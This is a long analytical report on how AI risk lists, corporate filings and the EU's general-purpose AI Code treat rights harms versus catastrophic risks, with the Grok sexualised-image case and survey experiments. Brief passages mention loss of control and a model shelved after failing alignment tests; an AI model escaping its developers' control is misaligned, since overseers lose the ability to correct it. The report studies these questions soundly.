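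Much of the pattern follows from the legal test, under which a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, hold or sell. Crashes lead to recalls and lawsuits, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents. People who suffer discrimination can complain, sue or take their business elsewhere. When a search engine weakens a country's independent press, the public bears the loss, and individual readers rarely have a legal claim. Even when companies disclose a harm, they often describe it as a danger to themselves. For 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents about AI safety, failures and limitations, companies named only themselves as possible victims in the relevant passages.

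A company's size may also affect which risks it discloses. In December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent and injured workers. Amazon had disclosed no matching risk, and it had a matching disclosure in force for only 8 of its 150 incidents. The injuries were serious, but Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in a company as large as Amazon.

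They observed filings but not costs, so they can't prove that the harms missing from the filings cost companies nothing. They did rule out one simpler explanation, that companies list few risks and miss some by chance. When they randomly shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in a given year, they found that companies would have disclosed 29% of social system harms in advance, compared with 1% in the actual data.

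Rights harms can enter the filings quickly, though. Companies missed 85% of representational harms, such as demeaning portrayals of a group, before 2024, and only 3% since. They don't seem to have learned from their own mistakes. Of 82 discrimination incidents involving a type of risk the company hadn't yet disclosed, only one led to a disclosure. Instead, many companies added several AI risks at about the same time after the release of ChatGPT, with a burst in early 2024. New EU rules came into force in the same period, and their effect can't be separated from ChatGPT's in this data.

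This comparison omits OpenAI, which had no SEC filings the study could use, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The filings therefore provide little direct evidence about the companies with the most detailed frontier frameworks. They are better evidence for a mechanism that could affect any company, in which the company adds a harm to its official list once that harm becomes expensive.

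### The Grok images

The sexualised images that people made with Grok around the start of 2026 are one example of this mechanism. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. Grok's image generation and editing became available to all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Anyone on the social network X could ask Grok to alter a photo of a real person, and the chatbot would post the result publicly.

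Use rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The New York Times, which published the article, ran two AI models on 525,000 of the images and had people check a selection. It estimated that at least 41% of all the images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

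The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the total over 11 days at 4.6 million images, which implies that about three million were sexualised. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in the total. A third count, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images, and 81% of these showed women.

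None of these figures is a count of people whom users undressed without permission. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included pictures of people in swimwear or underwear, and some of these may have shown willing adults or people who don't exist. But there was plainly a great deal of abuse. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 at its peak in 2023.

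xAI had a frontier framework at the time. The version that xAI (2025) dated 31 December 2025, the day of Musk's post, discusses "two major categories of AI risk—malicious use and loss of control". xAI had used the same two in its August 2025 version. Someone who undresses a classmate's photo is certainly a malicious user, so the first category is wide enough in principle to include this harm. Neither category is specific to sexual abuse, privacy or discrimination against women.

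By June 2026, the framework's domains included offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In that version, xAI (2026) acknowledges that harms in its listed domains may affect "fundamental rights", but does not list rights violations as a separate risk.

A framework built on capability thresholds would have been hard to apply to this case even if it had mentioned sexual images. The head of the Center for Countering Digital Hate pointed out that software for undressing people in photos already existed. Grok added ease of use and distribution through a huge social network. Three million such images would also fall outside OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

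Testers could have found the problem before release by giving the tool a photo and asking it to remove the clothes. Virginia argues that most major developers had already designed their products to prevent such images. It alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users, citing published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent", but it has not proven this motive. xAI replies that it promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool, and that it reports offenders to the police.

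On 8 January, X limited image creation to paying users, which Virginia says merely made the abuse profitable. About a week later, X said that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Grok's separate app and website still let users make sexual images in private. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) later reported that explicit images of celebrities were still available through Grok.

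Malaysia and Indonesia then announced temporary bans on Grok. SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its filing for a stock market listing, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In September, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI in California, alleging that Grok had used real images of her abuse to generate new ones. Virginia and Oregon sued in November, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation of its consumer protection law.

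This sequence matches what Allmendinger and colleagues found across many companies. A harm to people with little power over the developer became a quantified financial risk once regulators and victims could make the developer pay.

### Models held back after tests

Two events in 2026 support the other half of the claim, about what ethics taxonomies omit. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its developer's intentions.

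The four ethics taxonomies alone would have given a tester some reason to look for the first problem, since DeepMind's 2021 list includes malicious code, but almost no reason to look for the second. Alignment tests now affect commercial decisions, so a list with no heading for loss of control now omits something a major developer needs to check before release.

Neither decision shows that a catastrophe would otherwise have followed. Each company relied on its own tests and standards, and a company can delay a model for several reasons at once. But the tests found problems in actual models, which answers the objection that these risks are only speculation about future machines.

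Developers have also changed products because of rights harms, though in the best-documented cases they did so after the harm had occurred. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap, the company behind Snapchat, added safeguards to a chatbot that was already in use. The researchers attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure to investors. Grok's restrictions also came after harm and outside pressure.

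### What incident counts and capability tests cannot measure

In the comparison by Rao and colleagues, AI systems pursuing their own goals accounted for less than 1% of incidents. This is weak evidence that loss of control is unlikely, because incident records can't count disasters that haven't happened. Suppose, for illustration, that some kind of AI disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people. Ten years of perfect records would still have about a 90% chance of containing no such disaster, although the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year. The same reasoning applies to any rare and very large harm.

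Like the CSET framework, the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) separates harm that has occurred (incidents) from harm that might occur (hazards). In *xAI's Grok AI Accused of Generating Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2026), the OECD classifies the September lawsuit against xAI as an incident, on the grounds that people had already used the chatbot to make illegal images. A model that could break into a power company but has not done so could be a hazard at most. Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the monitor's incidents, so their 9,001 cases exclude hazards of this kind.

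Incident totals also undercount rights and labour harms for other reasons. Allmendinger and colleagues treat an ongoing episode and the lawsuits that follow it as one incident. By that rule, an episode involving three million images could count the same as one insulting reply from a chatbot. The databases rely on the media, which report more on large companies in English-speaking countries. Slow harms are also less likely to make the news. Low pay for data workers, for example, may last for years without a single event for a journalist to report. Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the risks researchers describe in the taxonomies Rao and colleagues used, but 4% of recorded incidents.

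Malicious actors account for 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of those that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to company filings, largely because reports of scams and deepfakes often don't name the AI system involved. The matched sample is therefore better evidence about failures of well-known products than about criminal use of AI.

Capability tests can reveal a danger before anyone is harmed, but they measure what a model can do, not what happens to people. A model might pass every test for hacking and biological weapons and still rank female job applicants below equally qualified men. Testing how well it reads CVs would not reveal this bias, because a biased model can read them as well as a fair one. Testers would have to compare how it ranks equally qualified men and women, and then find out how many employers follow its rankings.

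Testing a finished model would not show what a developer's contractors paid their data workers, or whether people have lost their jobs because of AI. Those questions require pay records, conversations with workers and employment data.

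## How lawmakers ranked the two sets of harms

The four versions of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models show how its drafters ranked catastrophic risks against harms to rights. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote them between November 2024 and July 2025 and explained many of their changes in writing. Discrimination was on the main list of risks in the first two versions and became optional in the third. In the final version, developers must consider it but may conclude that it falls outside the rules. They must always fully assess four other risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

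The experts had to write a list because the AI Act does not contain a definitive one. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in general terms, and Recital 110, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, gives examples. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act.

### From six listed risks to four

The law firm Latham & Watkins summarises the first draft's list as cyber offences, CBRN risks, loss of control, automated use of models for AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. The list therefore covered both sets of harms, but only one of its six entries, discrimination, was a rights harm. The draft also allowed for other systemic risks, such as risks to public health, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*.

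Critics said this list gave too much space to catastrophic risks. CDT Europe, a Brussels group that works on human rights in technology policy, complained that it favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over harms backed by good evidence. The list began with cyberattacks and CBRN weapons and ended with discrimination, and CDT Europe feared that companies would read this as an order of priority. It asked the drafters either to rank the risks from least to most speculative or to state that the order meant nothing. It also wanted them to add privacy, mass surveillance, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

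The drafters had counted discrimination as a risk only if it was both large-scale and illegal, and CDT Europe objected to both conditions. The word "large-scale" could lead companies to neglect discrimination against small minorities, whom the right to non-discrimination is meant to protect. The word "illegal", a condition that applied to no other risk on the list, could exclude unfair treatment on grounds that EU law doesn't yet recognise, such as social and economic status.

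Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) also argued that the list drew on topics that several large developers had already covered in published safety frameworks, so the drafters could expect those developers to accept it easily. But the list nearly missed what Hugging Face considered the main danger, which is unintentional harm from AI that companies deploy widely before it is ready. Hugging Face's examples included a global computer outage caused by faulty AI-written code and a system that badly summarises a person's history and legal situation when officials are deciding on unemployment benefits.

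Later events have weakened part of this criticism. In response to the first draft, CDT Europe argued that there was no clear evidence that current or imminent models added much to the risk of cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. In 2026 Anthropic restricted a model because of its hacking ability, and OpenAI paused some of its training because of another model's hacking ability. The argument about neglected harms doesn't depend on CDT Europe's claim, since discrimination can belong on the list even if cyberattacks do too.

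The European Commission's next version, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), divided the risks into two tiers. Signatories had to treat five "selected" risks as systemic: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination and loss of human oversight, which now included automated AI research. The second tier, which signatories only had to consider when looking for further systemic risks, included privacy infringements, surveillance, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. The drafters had thus added most of what CDT Europe asked for, but in the lower tier.

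Large-scale discrimination was one of the five selected risks in this draft, although *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) says the draft labelled it optional. The drafters gave the example of a model used to make automated decisions about many people, or as the basis for many other products that inherit its bias. They excluded deliberate misuse, so the entry covered only unintended discrimination.

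The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, removed discrimination from the selected risks, leaving only four. It listed discrimination with privacy, sexual abuse images and many other harms under "other types of risks for potential consideration". A signatory had to assess one of these only if it could reasonably foresee that its model would pose the risk and the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

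| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Loss of control | Listed | Selected, as loss of human oversight | Selected | Specified |
| Manipulation | Listed | Selected | Selected | Specified |
| Discrimination | Listed | Selected, if large-scale and illegal | Optional | Must consider |
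| Privacy | Not listed | For consideration | Optional | Must consider |
| Sexual abuse images | Not listed | For consideration | Optional | Must consider |

### Why the drafters demoted discrimination

The drafters gave two reasons in their notes on the third draft. They wanted the main list to cover only risks specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. They also considered some of the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the AI Act's own chapters on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

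Opponents suspected commercial pressure. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) describes a March 2025 workshop for civil society groups at which one participant spoke of a need to reduce the requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovations. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staff member, and Lazaro Cabrera and Harris belonged to the working group on the Code. Torchio and Goodgeri cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings with the Commission, and add that the US administration tried to influence the discussions.

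This shows that companies had the opportunity and motive to shorten the list, but not that they caused this change. The process had nearly 1,000 participants from industry, universities and civil society, and the drafters received 336 submissions on the second draft. The drafters might have reached the same reading of the Act without any lobbying.

There is better evidence that the companies' existing frameworks shaped the list. The second draft included "established practice" among its considerations for choosing a selected risk, meaning that developers, scientists or others had already shown they could assess the risk. *Civil society's urgent warning*, a letter from the Ada Lovelace Institute, the 5Rights Foundation, CDT Europe and others, quotes a further argument for the third draft, that companies would find it easier to comply with a safety framework of a kind many already used. The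 signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks cited in support of this approach set out to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse.

If regulators choose risks partly because companies already test for them, regulation can repeat the gaps in company policy, and companies can then cite the regulation as a reason not to close them. The drafters did not follow company practice completely, though. They kept manipulation on the main list in March 2025, a month before OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its own framework.

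### Must a systemic risk come from advanced capabilities?

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on a model.

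The drafters put most weight on the first part. On their reading, help with a biological weapon qualifies because a more capable model can give a novice assistance that a weaker one can't. Gender bias is harder to fit because much simpler software can also rank women below equally qualified men.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that the draft code tests for advanced capabilities twice. The Act already uses a technical threshold to decide which models count as having systemic risk. The drafters then required each risk from those models to be tied to the same kind of capability, so a model could be powerful enough to fall under the rules while most of its effects on people's rights did not. CDT would also count how widely people use a model, because a bias that matters little in one company's software can do far more damage in a model that underlies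 thousands of products.

The examples in Recital 110 support CDT's position, since they include harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues write that the legislators took the recital almost entirely from the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international agreement on advanced AI that also lists these harms. CDT adds that the Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents, including breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. In its view, it would be odd to require developers to report such a breach but not to try to foresee it.

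The legislators who had negotiated the Act also objected. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that these legislators explained in a public letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible, that a systemic risk can result simply from the large-scale adoption of AI models. The signatories came from several parties and included the Parliament's lead negotiator and a representative of Spain's Council presidency. Their letter is strong evidence of what the negotiators meant, but the drafters still had to apply the agreed text.

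Neither reading fits all of the wording well. If reach alone is enough, the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" adds very little to the definition. If a risk must come from something that only the most advanced models can do, it is hard to see why the definition mentions fundamental rights or why Recital 110 includes bias. Manipulation might fail that test too, since people can spread effective propaganda with older models or without any model.

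Under a middle reading, a risk would count if a model's advanced capabilities make it substantially worse, even if a weaker form existed before. CDT cites research that would meet this test. As language models grew larger, they became better at understanding African American English and also more prejudiced against people who use it. This finding undermines the idea that rights harms as a class have nothing to do with what makes a model advanced, though it covers one kind of bias and doesn't show that all discrimination grows with capability.

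### What the final Code requires

The Commission published the final version on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) removed the optional list. It names five broad types of risk, taken from the Act: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include threats to non-discrimination, privacy, economic security and democratic processes, as well as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

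ALLAI contributed to the consultations on the Code and had pressed for more attention to rights. In *GPAI Code of Practice*, it welcomes the change in the final text, which in its view no longer treats risks to fundamental rights as secondary. Torchio and Goodgeri also write that the final version does not distinguish between systemic risks. But a separate appendix still lists four "specified systemic risks", which developers identify through a shorter process than any other risk.

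For a risk such as discrimination, the developer must go through three steps before a full assessment begins:

1. It compiles a list of risks that its model could pose and that could be systemic. It must draw on the Code's examples, and must also take into account what it knows about its own model, similar models and past incidents.
2. It analyses the nature and sources of each risk. A systemic risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its impact can spread at scale. Other features, such as speed or harm that is difficult to reverse, count in favour but are not essential.
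3. It decides which of the risks on its list are systemic.

Samwald and colleagues have already decided that the four specified risks are systemic, so the developer skips these steps for them. It can't argue, for instance, that help with biological weapons is not specific to advanced models.

Once a developer has identified a systemic risk by either route, most of the remaining duties are the same. The developer must describe how the harm could happen, test the model with up-to-date methods, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm is. It must also decide in advance how much risk it will accept. If the risk exceeds that level, the developer may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk. Before putting the model on the market, it must report its reasoning and results to the EU's AI Office.

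For the four specified risks, developers must also set measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other systemic risk, they may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This makes sense for discrimination, which depends less on how much a model can do than on how it treats different people. A tier for bias might be based on the gap in how a model ranks equally qualified men and women, and a more capable model could have a smaller gap.

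The next table applies the five grades of coverage to the final Code.

| Test harm | Grade | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A novice gets help making a pathogen | Category with a duty attached | Specified risk, full assessment |
| Operators cannot stop an AI system | Category with a duty attached | Specified risk, full assessment |
| A hiring tool ranks women lower | Category with a duty attached | Developers must consider discrimination, and assess it fully only if they find it systemic |
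| Data workers label traumatic material for low pay | Absent | The Code covers risks that stem from the model |
| A state tracks a minority with AI | Mention under another heading | Privacy is an example of a rights risk |
| Many workers lose jobs or pay | Mention under another heading | "Economic security" is an example |

The Code therefore covers more of the rights and labour harms than OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks do, and it matches them on the two catastrophic risks. For the rights harms, though, the only duty certain to apply is to consider the risk.

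### A two-billion-euro loss under each version

Suppose thousands of employers screen applicants with tools built on one advanced model. The model ranks women lower than equally qualified men, and as a result two million women each lose €1,000 in pay, a total of €2 billion.

The second draft would have required the model's developer to treat this as a systemic risk if the discrimination was illegal. The developer would have had to define the level of discrimination it considered unacceptable and explain how it would keep the model below that level.

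Under the third draft, the developer could have left the risk out of its assessment by concluding that biased rankings were not specific to high-impact capabilities. It could have done this however large the loss was, because the two conditions were separate.

Under the final Code, the developer must at least consider discrimination. A loss of €2 billion across thousands of employers is strong evidence of a significant impact on the market, and the bias spreads at scale because every tool built on the model can inherit it. The developer's best argument for doing no more than considering the risk is again that it is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because older screening software was biased too.

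A critic could reply that employers adopted these tools because the model could read CVs in any language or format, which older software could not do. If so, the model's advanced capabilities explain why one bias reached two million people. The Code lets the developer decide this question first, although the developer has a commercial interest in the answer.

The loss would be far too small to count as severe under OpenAI's framework. The Code sets no minimum sum, but the word "specific" could still exclude this loss, or one ten times as large.

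The same word matters for sexual images. Critics of the third draft warned in March 2025 that it made considering them optional, and nine months later people used Grok to make them in enormous numbers. The final Code names such images as a risk to consider. But a developer in xAI's position could argue that older software made them too, so the harm was not specific to its model's most advanced capabilities. The two sides of the legal dispute disagree about whether Grok's much greater reach would be enough to make the harm specific.

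### How the Code applies in late 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. ALLAI lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that had signed the Code by that month. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code could harm innovation in Europe. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

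The AI Office gave signatories a year to adjust. *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) quotes its assurance that during that year it would treat them as acting in good faith and would not accuse them of violating the Act. Under the timetable published in 2025, the Office's enforcement powers began in August 2026, so that year is over. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply with the Act.

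Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. If a court adopted the wider reading of Article 3(65), a developer could follow the Code's filter correctly and still fail to assess a risk that the Act covers.

The four specified risks appear to have influenced the frameworks that companies published in 2026 more than the longer list of examples did. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers all four, and xAI had added manipulation to its framework by June.

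These documents can't show whether either company considered discrimination. For each model, the developer sends the AI Office a report that includes how it identified risks, and the public may see only a summary. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether a developer examined discrimination carefully and ruled it out or only mentioned it in a single line.

Developers also decide how much risk is acceptable, even for the four specified risks. The Code requires them to assess these risks by a set procedure, but it doesn't fix the level of danger at which they must stop. ALLAI argues that companies should not be the ones to judge risks to democracy or public safety.

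Rights harms get firmer treatment after a model is released. According to ALLAI, signatories must report a violation of fundamental rights within 15 days of learning that their model was involved, the same deadline as for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure is two days. So a developer that has ruled out discrimination as a systemic risk may still have to report a case of it later.

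### Dividing the harms among several laws

The drafters' second reason for demoting discrimination was that other laws deal with it better. This is a serious argument, because a statute on one danger doesn't have to mention every other danger. Its strength depends on whether the other laws place a duty on someone who can prevent the harm, and CDT examined each of those laws.

The AI Act may not prevent a hiring tool from inheriting bias from its underlying model. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, meaning finished products such as the tool, and their strength depends on how the Act classifies the product. If the tool counts as high-risk, its maker must manage risks to fundamental rights, but only those it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users adequate technical information. Bias from the underlying model may be beyond the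 maker's control. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems to check their data for bias, but CDT argues that this helps only if the company that trained the model also makes the tool. Public authorities and certain private services must separately assess effects on fundamental rights, but this requirement doesn't cover most employers.

The other three laws don't fill this gap. The GDPR protects personal data, and regulators decide case by case whether it applies to an AI model. The Digital Services Act requires only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The Digital Markets Act covers large companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", but doesn't require them to assess risks to rights.

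CDT describes the limits of each law persuasively but says little about what downstream companies can do without access to the model's training. A toolmaker can test for bias with matching CVs and choose another model if the gap in results is too large. It also knows that its customers are hiring, while the model's developer may not know how most customers use the model. It is therefore reasonable to give makers of hiring tools a large share of the duty, as long as developers provide the information they need. CDT also found the third draft weak on this point, because it required developers to document how they looked for bias in their data but not to share those methods with the companies that build on their models.

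The argument for leaving a harm to others is much weaker for child sexual abuse material. Researchers have found such images in a public dataset used to train image models, but Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues point out that this was possible only because the dataset was open. Often only the developer can inspect a model's training data and remove the images. A company that later builds an app on the model can block some requests but can't undo the training.

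Whether it makes sense to leave a harm off one list therefore depends on the harm. The AI Act's stated purpose includes protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, its definition of systemic risk covers both sets of harms, and its rules for AI systems address rights in more detail than the Code does. So the Code's four specified risks are poor evidence that European lawmakers ignored people's rights.

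The ranking still affects who is responsible for each harm. One company must test for the four specified risks before release and can't dismiss them as irrelevant, but responsibility for discrimination is split among a model developer, a toolmaker and an employer, each of which may have grounds to think the problem belongs to another. Torchio and Goodgeri recommend adding discrimination to the Code's list when the AI Office next reviews it, in 2027 at the latest.

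That would not help the people who label traumatic material for low pay, and none of the laws the drafters named is a labour law. Employment law may protect data workers inside the EU, but developers can buy the same work from contractors elsewhere.

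## Experiments on attention and on safeguards

Over successive drafts, the EU Code dropped discrimination from its main list of risks but kept loss of control. The drafts can't show whether worry about loss of control caused the neglect of discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi tested a version of that claim on the public and found no consistent evidence that reading about AI catastrophe makes people less worried about bias or job losses. Other researchers have tested whether safeguards do harm. Several common filters make more mistakes with African American English than with standard English, though the mistakes include both wrongly blocking text and wrongly letting it through.

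### The distraction argument

Critics of the focus on extinction say that it uses up something scarce. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments, funders and universities can deal with only a few AI problems at a time.
2. Extinction is a bigger stake than any other, so people who take it seriously rank it first.
3. Company heads and famous scientists promote it, and they have access to governments that the victims of a biased algorithm lack.
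4. Discrimination, privacy and labour rights therefore get less money, research and legislation than they otherwise would.

Silva and Oduro, who hold this view, support the second step by quoting Max Tegmark, who said that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said that machines that outsmart people are a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. On the third step, *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk from AI had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by late 2023. Silva and Oduro add that the effect could last because frontier frameworks determine which tests developers build, and those tests shape which research gets funded and published.

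The argument has support well beyond AI ethics. A 2023 *Nature* editorial made it, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites critics who apply it to research and regulation. The UK House of Lords, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, although its committee did not rule out catastrophic risks.

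The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is weakest in its causal claim. One version holds that such talk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that faster development then made more people worry about extinction. It adds that companies' recent public statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands.

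### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants in the US, the second had 1,500 each in the US and the UK, and the third had 4,800 in the US.

In an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, some participants read five headlines with opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

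The existential headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential risk, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument held for individual readers, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
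| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are positive, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The seventh is a fall of 0.42 points in the second study, with a P value just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. That fall deserves some weight, but the larger third study didn't reproduce it. The third study's unadjusted P values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way on the ten-point scale, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points in likelihood or impact is unlikely.

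Participants also started out more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

One commentary, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, concludes from this that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because participants rated each harm separately and could give every one a ten, whereas a legislature with limited time has to choose. They also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more narrowly that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether distraction affects funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

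### Money, research and legislative time

The available evidence on institutions is weaker than experimental evidence. The Ford Foundation increased its grants to two prominent ethics organisations after the extinction statement of May 2023. In 2021 it gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three. Its grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms. Funders may have been responding to ChatGPT, or may have made their decisions before the extinction debate began, so the figures mainly rule out an immediate collapse in support.

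Ethics papers grew in number as fast as the conferences that Silva and Oduro studied, though safety papers overtook ethics papers. But at machine learning and language conferences alone, the ethics share had fallen to 4.2% by 2025. Papers are also a poor proxy for jobs, because a university can hire only safety researchers for years while its existing ethics staff keep publishing.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in the autumn of 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement. Days later, the UK's AI Safety Summit devoted three of its four roundtables on risk to subjects connected with existential risk and one to democracy, human rights and fairness. The summit fits better than the order with the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from present harms, but the summit's organisers said that other international processes and national law were better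 suited to the wider social harms.

None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. Ethics might have received even more money, or the attention may have helped both fields. A better test would compare funders that took up extinction risk with similar funders that didn't, and track what each spent on present harms.

### What researchers say they fear

Surveys of AI researchers can show whether they worry about one set of harms or both, but the results depend heavily on the question asked.

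In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name the one thing that worried them most and received 3,718 free-text answers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

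O'Donovan and colleagues present the last figure as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term risks, but it partly reflects how they divided the answers. Existential risk and "alignment and control" together reach up to 7.4%, more than bias and about the same as jobs, though the total may be lower because an answer could count under several headings. The top category, misuse, is also vague. Karanam writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse gave a specific case, so the 10.6% could include both deepfakes and pathogens.

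O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers to take their survey and report a response rate of 7.6%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts the rate at 4% and calls the method worse than that of AI Impacts' own survey, which had a 15% rate. The two figures for the O'Donovan survey are consistent, because 7.6% of those invited started the questionnaire and 4.3% ended up in the final data. By either count, more than nine in ten of the invited researchers are missing, and they may have different worries from those who took part.

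AI Impacts instead asked 2,778 researchers for probabilities in a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). Half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objected that asking the question this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. But the survey also covered other harms. According to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, 86% had substantial or extreme concern about misinformation and 71% warned that AI could widen inequality.

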